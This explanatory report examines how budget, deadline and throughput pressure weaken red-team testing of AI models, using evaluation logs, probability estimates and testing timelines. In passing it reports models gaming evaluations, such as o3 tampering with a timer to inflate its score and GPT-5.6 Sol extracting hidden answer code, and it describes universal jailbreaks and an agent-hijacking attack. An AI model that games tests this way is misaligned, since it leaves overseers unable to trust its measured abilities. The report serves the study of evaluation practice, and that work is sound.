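# How budget and throughput pressure weaken adversarial testing of AI systems

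## What adversarial evaluation involves and what limits it

Adversarial evaluation means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. A tester might try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to grow a dangerous pathogen, or hide a command on a web page to see whether an AI agent that reads the page will obey it. The testers and any programs that generate attacks for them are called a red team, a term from military exercises. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, trace the company's use of outside red teams to the launch of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. They also describe a red team that discovered GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice when it spoke aloud.

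No red team can try everything, and how much it tries depends on its test budget, meaning the working hours, calendar days, money, model queries and computing power it may use. Ahmad and colleagues list the time and money that red teaming takes among its main limitations. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, makes a similar point in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It says that manual testing takes substantial time and resources, and that the outcome depends so heavily on the testers' skill and creativity that even expert teams may miss new attacks.

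Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer, do some of this work. Before a release they usually test a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, which may differ from the version released to the public. The developer then describes the tests and their results in a system card, the report it publishes with the model. Outside researchers have begun to study these cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares that card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google to judge how far a reader could verify them.

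### The steps of an evaluation

In November 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, spent two weeks evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and published a dated log of the work. METR measured the model's abilities and checked whether the model hid them, but did not attack its safeguards. An attack on safeguards starts with much the same steps, though, and the log records how METR spent the two weeks.

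An evaluation starts with an agreement on scope: which harms to look for, what sort of attacker to assume, which version of the model to test, and what the evaluator may publish. Reaching this agreement takes calendar time and senior staff hours but hardly any computing power. Outside evaluators of OpenAI's models sign non-disclosure agreements and submit their reports for approval before publication, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Evaluators also begin to cut work at this stage. METR examined whether GPT-5 might sabotage work inside OpenAI, but it left most of that question out of its evaluation of a later model, partly because a convincing answer might have required a much deeper collaboration with OpenAI.

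Getting access mainly takes up calendar time. METR received one checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that OpenAI regarded the second as final, and on 12 November that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally run its tests again. On 14 November METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report. The testing window, the calendar time between first access and the deadline for results, can therefore be much longer than the time an evaluator spends on the right model. Windows can also be much shorter than METR's. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled largely by an AI model, records one of three working days. Developers can give testers more time by sharing an early checkpoint, but as Ahmad and colleagues point out, the findings may be obsolete once the developer has improved the model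 or added safeguards.

The testers then build their tools, which takes skilled labor and some money for trial runs. The most important tool is usually the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. Using its own harness, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours 42 minutes. With OpenAI's Codex harness, the estimate was less than one hour. The comparison is rough because METR could not run both harnesses on exactly the same tasks. Still, an evaluator with time only for the ready-made Codex harness would probably have reported that the model was much less capable.

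Adjusting the harness, prompts and settings in this way is part of elicitation, which means drawing out the strongest performance or the worst behaviour a model can produce. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, says in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators who do too little elicitation risk badly misjudging what a model can do. It advises them to tune their prompts on one set of test items and report the score from another, and to start with small runs to catch mistakes early. Both precautions save trouble later but delay the first usable result.

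Exploration, the search for failures, takes hours, queries and computing power, and nobody can predict how much it will need. Testers of safeguards often look for a universal jailbreak, one attack pattern that gets past a model's safeguards on many different harmful requests. The Decoder reported that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic said that government institutes and outside organisations had spent thousands of hours on its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without finding any, according to Quartz (2026). UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. It also describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, so a budget that was ample for one model may be far too small for its successor.

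Automated search shifts the work from people to machines. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that one measured portion of its automated red teaming used about 200,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). That figure includes only the computing power used to generate the attacked model's answers, not the computing power used by the attacking models.

Next the testers confirm what they have found, which takes experts' time. A monitoring program flagged 27 of METR's 385 task attempts as possible cheating. METR's staff read all 27 and judged that 14 were real cheating. Scoring those 14 as failures lowered the headline estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

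Confirmation can also show that a finding is more serious than it first seemed. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Its team first thought the flaws were useless to attackers. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the team then analyzed the flaws further and combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, which worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. If the team had run out of time after its first look, it would presumably have reported both flaws as harmless.

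Reporting takes hours of writing and then days of waiting while the developer reviews the text. METR states that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but also that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. The evaluator then waits for the fix and cannot control how long it takes. OpenAI took no more than one business day to repair the flaws that CAISI found. Some repairs take longer because the developer must retrain the classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

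The last step is to retest the system to check whether the fix works. Retesting takes more hours and queries, plus calendar time after the fix, so it is the easiest step to drop when a release date is close. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but The Decoder reports that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. An earlier collaboration, from May to August 2025, went better. UK AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again, with roughly weekly meetings and more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says it did not tie this work to any single launch. By the end, universal attacks on the full system required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many alarms.

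### Who does the testing

Developers' own teams have the deepest access. OpenAI's internal red team could read Astra's reasoning and the confidential rules behind its safeguards, and it found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming firms less access. They could see where the safeguards had blocked an attack, but they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the card does not apply the same criteria to both, but they fit the common view that access matters as much as effort.

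Such firms belong to the second group, contracted experts, along with individual specialists in fields like virology or law. OpenAI offers payment to all its outside assessors, sometimes as free use of its models, and says no payment depends on the results. Crowd workers are paid to do many small tasks, such as writing attack prompts or rating answers. They produce training data as well as tests, and Anthropic covers them under training in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The software testers use also affects how they work. Ahmad and colleagues contrast a chat window, which encourages exploration, with a data-labelling screen, which restricts people to set tasks.

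Non-profit evaluators such as METR choose more of their own questions, but they still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. METR acknowledges that companies have given it access and free model use. It can also work without their help. METR's *Evaluation reports*, for example, marks its studies of the Chinese DeepSeek models as having had no company involvement. Non-profits also do not have to time their evaluations to model releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during one fixed month.

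Government institutes bring national security expertise that few private testers have. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. But a developer can exclude an institute from testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

Public competitions offer prizes to anyone who can break a model. They bring in many attackers with different approaches, and developers can reuse the attacks. The security firm Gray Swan, for example, ran 1,810 attacks from its competitions against GPT-6 Astra.

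### Deadlines, fixed prices and throughput targets

All these testers work within different kinds of limits. A deadline limits calendar time, a fixed price limits how much effort is paid for, and a throughput target sets how many items a tester must finish. People tend to describe all three as "not enough time", which hides that any one of them can constrain the work when the other two do not.

In a hypothetical case, a bank hires a firm with two testers to attack its new customer-service chatbot, which launches in five working days. The bank will pay for 200 hours of testing and sets no minimum number of test cases. Working eight hours a day, the two testers can complete only 80 of those hours before launch. The firm could add testers, but they would have to learn the system first, and they could not make the bank's engineers repair it any faster. The firm would probably skip retesting the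 chatbot after the repairs.

Now suppose the launch is three months away and there is still no minimum, but the bank pays a flat fee that covers 40 hours. The testers use up those hours by the middle of the third day, with almost three months left, and the firm pays for every further hour itself. Such a firm would probably reuse old tools instead of building new ones, and stop once it had enough findings for a respectable report.

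In the third version, the launch is again three months away and the bank pays for every hour worked, but each tester must file 40 finished test cases a day. That leaves 12 minutes per case. A tester who spends three hours following up an odd answer falls 15 cases behind. A later launch or a larger fee wouldn't help as long as the daily quota stands.

Each limit therefore needs a different remedy, and a client who applies the wrong one may spend a lot for nothing. Contracts often combine limits, such as a fixed fee for a fixed number of cases by a fixed date, and it then takes care to identify which one is weakening the testing. All of these limits can be changed. For example, OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards.

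Production pressure is the pressure that schedules, budgets and output targets put on people whose work also protects safety. It can make a test less thorough even if nobody tells the tester to skip a check, because the tester immediately sees how another hour of testing would affect the schedule or budget but may never learn of the flaw they would have found in that hour.

Evaluators who have to cut part of their work get little guidance on what to cut. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to weigh thoroughness against cost, but it says that what evaluators with few resources should prioritize is an open question, and its guide does not cover red-team testing.

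## How the chance of finding a flaw depends on effort

Cutting a test budget lowers the chance of finding each flaw, by an amount that can be estimated with simple probability. Real testing only roughly meets the assumptions behind these calculations, so they are better for comparing budgets than for predicting results.

### Independent attempts

Suppose a model has one flaw, and each attempt by the testers has the same probability p of exposing it, however the other attempts turn out. One attempt misses the flaw with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one attempt finds the flaw is therefore:

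1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, then 100 attempts find the flaw only 63% of the time. It takes about 300 attempts to reach 95%.

The formula also shows how quickly a budget can become too small. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request were an independent attempt with the same chance of getting through, ten attempts would have a 99.5% chance of at least one success against Sol and a 59% chance against Astra. To reach a 95% chance, testers would need six attempts against Sol and 34 against Astra. The real numbers would differ because some requests are much more likely to get through than others, and because OpenAI has safeguards besides the model's refusals.

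### When testers find nothing

A series of failed attempts limits how large p can plausibly be, but it doesn't show that p is zero. Statisticians usually calculate a 95% upper bound, the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. They find it by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np is close to −ln 0.05, which is about 3. The upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n.

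After 300 failed attempts, the testers can say with 95% confidence that p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is below about 1%. A service that received a million similar requests a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need three million attempts without a success. Halving the number of attempts doubles the bound. So a finding of no successful attacks means little unless the reader also knows how many attempts the testers made.

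### Rare flaws and small budgets

A model usually has many flaws, some much rarer than others, and the formula applies to each of them separately. With three different budgets, the chances of finding a flaw are as follows:

| Chance that one attempt exposes the flaw | 1,000 attempts | 500 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 63% |
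| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 1.0% |

Halving the budget from 1,000 attempts to 500 barely changes the chance of finding the common flaws, but it nearly halves the chance of finding the rarest one. A client who ordered both tests would see the same common flaws in both reports and might conclude that the extra 500 attempts were a waste of money. Whether the client would be wrong depends on how much harm the rare flaws can do. A flaw that appears once in 10,000 attempts hardly matters if it makes a chatbot rude, but it matters a lot if it lets a patient attacker get help with a weapon.

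### Similar attempts

Real attempts are rarely independent, because testers often reword an attack that has just failed. If the idea behind the attack cannot work on the model being tested, no rewording will help.

Suppose each new idea has a 5% chance of being workable, and an attempt based on a workable idea succeeds half the time. A team that tries 30 versions of each of ten ideas finds the flaw about 40% of the time, while a team that tries five versions of each of 60 ideas finds it about 95% of the time. Both teams could truthfully report 300 attempts, but the bound of 3/n would be badly misleading for the first team. Its 300 failures would be closer to ten independent ones, which are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. New ideas usually take longer to think of than new versions of old ones, so a tester who is short of time will tend to produce more versions.

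*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI models gain from repeated tries at the same problem. It studied problem-solving, not attacks on safeguards, so its results are only a rough guide to red teaming. Each model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended when a second model judged that three answers in a row meant the same thing. On a mathematics benchmark and a medical one, the models made 90% of their gains from repetition within the first three answers. On other benchmarks, this took as many as 14.

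Feedback made a large difference on one of the benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields. When the models were told after each answer whether it was right, repeated attempts raised their score by 25.2 percentage points, compared with 9.3 points without feedback. On three of the other four benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on final success. Red teams might also benefit from seeing which safeguard stopped an attack, but the study did not test this.

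Learning can also make a series of attempts more productive than the formula implies. A tester who works out why an attack failed has a better chance with the next one, so p rises as the work goes on. If the budget ends early, the tester loses the later attempts, which were the most likely to succeed.

### Forty hours over eight risk areas

Human testers usually measure their effort in hours, not attempts. If the chance of discovery is the same in every hour and a flaw takes T hours to find on average, testers who search for t hours miss it with probability exp(−t/T). This is the continuous version of (1 − p)^n.

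UK AISI has published times that suggest realistic values for T. The 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart came from two tests of safeguards against biological misuse. In the first, an expert needed only ten minutes to find and apply a vulnerability that was already public. In the second, the expert needed more than seven hours to develop a new universal jailbreak. Each figure comes from a single test, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The Decoder reported six hours for GPT-5.5, which is close to the longer of these times.

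Suppose that a team has 40 hours to test eight risk areas and gives each of them five hours. One area contains a jailbreak that takes seven hours to find on average. If the rate of discovery is constant, the team misses it with probability exp(−5/7), or about 49%. If the team spends two of the five hours on setup, such as learning the system and preparing its tools, that probability rises to about 65%. With the same three hours of searching, the chance of missing a jailbreak that takes ten minutes to find on average is less than one in 60 million.

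Because setup time is fixed, a budget cut also reduces searching time by a larger percentage than it reduces the budget. If the client cuts the 40 hours to 32, each area gets four hours, and setup still takes two of them. The 20% budget cut therefore removes a third of the searching time and raises the chance of missing the seven-hour jailbreak to 75%. To lower that chance to 5%, the team would need 21 hours of searching in each area, or 184 hours in total with setup, which is more than four times the original budget.

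The team could also improve its chances by dividing its hours unequally. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse requests but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Suppose that, similarly, one of the eight areas is strongly defended and the other seven are weakly defended. After 16 hours of setup, the team could search each weak area for one hour and still have 17 hours for the strong one. It would then miss the seven-hour jailbreak about 9% of the time, and a ten-minute jailbreak in any given weak area about 0.2% of the time.

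But testers can plan this way only if they know where the defences are strong. The developer may be able to tell them, but they can't infer it from how capable the model is. When UK AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, it found almost no relationship, with the scores accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them.

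All of these percentages assume a constant rate of discovery, which is probably wrong for difficult jailbreaks. Suppose instead that the testers must complete two steps in order, such as finding a weakness and then making it work on many kinds of request, and that each step takes three and a half hours on average. The average total is still seven hours, but a team with five hours of searching now misses the jailbreak 58% of the time instead of 49%. With three hours, it misses it 79% of the time instead of 65%. When the work has to proceed in stages, the simple formula therefore underestimates how often short tests miss a jailbreak.

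### Budgets measured in tokens

When evaluators test what a model can do by itself, such as whether it can break into a computer network, they have to limit how long it may work. They usually set this limit in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. If the limit is too low, the model stops before it has finished, and the evaluators record a failure.

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests that the institute ran with the AI security company Irregular. Models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, much more than usual. They solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates increased roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

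UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. This is a gain of a little over five percentage points each time the token budget doubles. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would require more than a billion tokens. The institute warns that its samples were too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that cyber tasks may not be typical.

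A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, compared the tokens that models needed with the time that the same tasks take skilled people, using the successful run with the fewest tokens for each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. Models needed thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for an hour-long task. For example, no model with a budget of less than 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

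The token budget changes the estimate of how dangerous a model might be. UK AISI also estimated the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. An evaluator who kept the old limit to make results comparable would therefore underestimate the newest models most.

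Larger token budgets help much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models far more tokens than published tests normally allow. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose by about 12 points when the budget grew from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by a similar amount. But on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points, and on the medical benchmark HealthBench the extra tokens made almost no difference. The cyber tasks were among the clearest cases for a larger budget, because all ten models tested on them were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

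The most recent test shows what such budgets mean in hours and dollars. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers the institute's hardest simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted way in. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The median time was 15.4 hours and the median cost was $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

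An evaluator who stopped every run after 24 hours would have counted at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures. Money is unlikely to have been the reason for stopping early, since a dozen runs at $429 each cost about $5,000. Calendar time can be the tighter limit. Constantin writes that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. An evaluator can run many copies of a test at once, but four days leave little time to repeat a 43-hour run after finding a mistake in the setup. A dozen runs is also a small sample. Even if all 12 succeed, the result is compatible, at the 95% level, with a model that fails as often as 22% of the time.

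### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

No evaluator can make as many requests as the public will. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate from a small test how a model will behave over far more requests. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

Jones and colleagues estimated how likely each request was to produce a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. An ordinary test records only whether each answer was harmful, so a request that the model refuses 99 times out of 100 will probably look safe if the tester tries it once, even though its elicitation probability is 1%. The team measured these probabilities either by collecting many answers to the same request or by calculating how likely the model was to write one particular harmful answer.

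They then looked at the most dangerous requests in the sample and found that the highest elicitation probability rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows. Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, or 10^−3, and the worst of 1,000 requests has one of 1 in 100, or 10^−2. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2, with ten times as many requests. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase, it will be about 1.33 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 0.89 for the worst of 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 5% and 13%. Testers who tried only 1,000 requests, none of which succeeded more than 1% of the time, could thus have predicted that a larger set would include a request that works about 13% of the time.

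Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. The team fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it to larger numbers of requests. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

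The forecasts can also be combined into the chance that at least one request out of n will produce a harmful answer. When each request i has its own probability p_i, the formula for independent attempts becomes:

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

This total can be large even when every p_i is tiny. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

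To check the method, the team generated large sets of requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used a small part of each set to predict the rest. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of sample sizes and models, their forecasts of the worst request came that close 72% of the time. The forecasts underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true risk of 0.1% or 10%.

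Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but ignores other equally harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a word that would indicate a harmful answer. They correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. This method needs a smaller test than the very large one it replaces, but sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 requests still means generating 100,000 answers.

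The method also has more serious weaknesses. Because it relies on only ten values, an unusual sample can make the forecast inaccurate. The team never forecast to more than 1,000 times the size of the test, while a popular model receives billions of requests. They also assumed that future requests would resemble those in the test. Real attackers adapt to a model's defences, and a sample of today's requests contains no information about kinds of attack that nobody has tried yet. The method is therefore most useful for predicting how often known kinds of request will get through at scale, and can't replace the search for new ones.

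Small samples can help testers decide where to search. In one study, researchers used them to predict whether a cheap or an expensive attacking model would find the more dangerous requests for the same money. Their predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often better. When one option was more than 100 times better than the other, they were right 79% of the time.

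### Diminishing returns

In the example of the seven-hour jailbreak, later hours of testing add less than earlier ones. The chance of finding it is 51% after five hours of searching, the next five hours add 25 percentage points, and the five after that add 12. The token results also show diminishing returns, since each further gain requires doubling the budget. Some spending also achieves nothing. UK AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success, counting failed attempts, first fell and then rose as they allowed longer runs. UK AISI expects such a rise once extra effort mostly prolongs runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake.

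These are good reasons not to keep enlarging a budget that is already large, but much weaker reasons to accept a small one, which leaves out hours that are still productive. The value of an hour also depends on how much harm the flaw would cause. If missing the seven-hour jailbreak would cost the developer $1 million, searching for 21 hours instead of 20 would be worth about $7,600, even though it raises the chance of finding the jailbreak by only about 0.76 percentage points. Even if there were only a one in ten chance that the jailbreak existed, the extra hour would be worth about $760, which is probably more than it costs.

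Evaluators can also easily mistake a fault in the test for diminishing returns. McFadyen and colleagues note that results can level off because the evaluator limited the number of steps, or because the model had no good way to keep track of a long task. Even a genuine plateau can have different causes. On The Last Ones, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview stopped improving before the budget ran out. The researchers think that Sonnet had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. Similarly, when human testers go a week without new findings, it might mean that few flaws remain or that the team has run out of ideas. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends automated tests once the estimates are precise or stable enough, but a stable estimate doesn't show which ideas a team has failed to try.

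### What attackers can spend

After release, a model faces everyone who wants to misuse it, and their combined effort can easily exceed the testers'. Suppose the jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours on average would take an amateur 70. If 1,000 amateurs each try independently for one hour, the chance that they all miss it is less than one in a million, compared with 49% for the expert team with five hours. In practice, many amateurs would copy the same published tricks, so their hours would count for less. However, only one of them has to succeed and share the result.

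Attackers also have disadvantages. Developers can monitor their requests and close their accounts, while official testers can work openly and may learn how the safeguards function. A good tester should therefore accomplish more in an hour than an attacker, so comparing hours alone is incomplete.

When an AI model carries out the attack itself, the comparison is mostly about money, and the amounts are small. The Decoder reports UK AISI's figures for one attempt of 100 million tokens on a simulated network. An attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, roughly $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also an open model. An attacker with $1,000 could make 11 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper attempts are less likely to succeed but still have a chance, since UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber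 tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Real networks usually have people defending them, and the simulated ones did not, so these prices probably understate the cost of a successful attack. But they still give testers a minimum budget. If an individual can afford 100 million tokens per attempt, an evaluator who stops at 2.5 million measures what the model could do for an attacker who gives up after spending a few dollars at most.

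## What a fixed release date cuts out of testing

When a developer hands over a model three days late but keeps the release date, the evaluator loses three days of elicitation, reading transcripts (the full records of what the model did in each attempt), confirmation, fixes and retests. Setup and reporting are hard to shorten, because nobody can test a model before the connection to it works, and the developer needs a report in time for the system card.

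### A ten-day schedule

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a process for measuring what a model can do that typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first set up access and adjust the harness on a small set of tasks. They then give the model six attempts at each task in a larger set, for a total of about 1,000 attempts. In theory these take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because its software breaks or a task needs repair. Staff then check the attempts for cheating and for signs that the model had too few tokens.

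METR's process contains no fixes or retests. Suppose an evaluator of safeguards adds both and plans ten working days that end on the release date. Access then comes three days late, and the evaluator divides up the remaining seven days:

| Step | Planned days | Days after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up access | 1 | 1 |
| Elicitation | 2 | 1 |
| Main run of attacks | 2 | 2 |
| Reading transcripts and confirming findings | 2 | 1 |
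| Developer's fixes | 1 | 1 |
| Retest | 1 | 0 |
| Final report | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

The window has shrunk by 30%, from ten days to seven. But setup, the main run and the report still take four days, so the time for everything else has halved, from six days to three. If the software breaks and the main run takes three days instead of two, only two days are left for everything else.

The retest is the step most at risk, because it can't begin until the testers have confirmed a flaw and the developer has fixed it. Elicitation and reading are also at risk, because few people notice when an evaluator does less of them. Skipping the main run would leave a report with no results, but cutting elicitation from two days to one still produces a score, and a reader can't tell how much higher it should have been.

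Evaluators can recover some of the loss by having extra staff share the reading and by using the three days of waiting to prepare their harness on an older model, but they can't prepare for behaviour that only the new model shows.

METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, it estimated that the model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert about 11 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these numbers robust. Still, an evaluator who ran the same tests and had no time to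 look for cheating would have reported the estimate above 270 hours.

### Short evaluations in 2024 and 2025

METR has said that short access weakened its results. In 2024 it had about ten days with early models of OpenAI's o1 family and could not confidently put an upper limit on what they could do. Small changes to the harness had produced large gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable when access ended. In February 2025 METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before release.

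METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, lasted 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card. METR called this a "relatively short time", TechCrunch reported. It had tried only simple harnesses and expected more elicitation to raise the models' scores.

METR did find a serious problem in those 15 days. o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of all attempts, and the cheating was concentrated in certain tasks. On one that asked it to speed up a computation, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for instance by changing the timer so that its program seemed implausibly fast. If METR had run only six attempts at this task, with the same rate of cheating, it would have had about a one in four chance of seeing no tampering.

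The Financial Times published the best-known report on testing time in the same month. Citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, it wrote that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, and that they described the newer tests as less thorough and short of resources. The sources believed that OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some evaluators had less than a week.

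TechBriefly (2025) reports that people who tested GPT-4 discovered some of its concerning capabilities only after two months. If finding such a capability took two months on average, and the rate of discovery were constant, a tester with one week would have about an 11% chance of finding it. This estimate is pessimistic for o3, because by 2025 evaluators had better tools and knew more about where to look.

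The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had skipped some of the most laborious tests on its newer models. The company had promised to test whether fine-tuning, or extra training on specialised data, could make a model more useful for building biological weapons. Such tests require custom datasets and outside experts. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that the safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

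The sources were anonymous, and testers usually know only how much time they had themselves. METR had 15 days with o3, so not every tester had less than a week. But METR found even 15 days too short, which supports the main complaint. Six months is also a generous baseline for judging later models, since it comes from a single release.

### Access in 2026

The complaints continued as models became more capable. In July 2026 some testers said they were getting far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers also often had to share one connection to the model with other testers. The developer capped the traffic on this connection, so the testers quickly reached the limit and couldn't finish large evaluations before the release.

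A shared connection can shorten a testing window as much as a late start. Suppose an evaluator plans 1,000 attempts of 5 million tokens each, and the connection carries 2 million tokens a minute. With sole use of the connection, the evaluator would finish in about 42 hours. If five testers shared it equally, the same work would take almost nine days. To finish in the two days that the schedule above allows for the main run, the evaluator would have to cut each attempt to about 1.15 million tokens, which would make the model look less capable on long tasks.

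Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short windows and limited connections both arise because companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator can therefore ask for another week but cannot insist on it.

Evaluators' limited capacity is a second constraint, and developers are only partly responsible for it. In May 2026 METR listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among recent models for which it had published no measurement, and attributed such gaps to its limited capacity. It published a figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview but labelled it "early". METR had tested an early version of that model in a "limited window". It also warned that its tasks could no longer give reliable estimates above 16 hours, a problem that more access would not have solved.

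Few developers publish how long outside testers had. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, collected some figures in 2025 by sending the companies a survey. It asked for the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had received before a release. For 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the dates of its work with four private red-teaming firms. Together with METR's own statements, these make up the following record:

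| Model | Tester | Stated access before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | METR | 1 week | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | 15 days | OpenAI |
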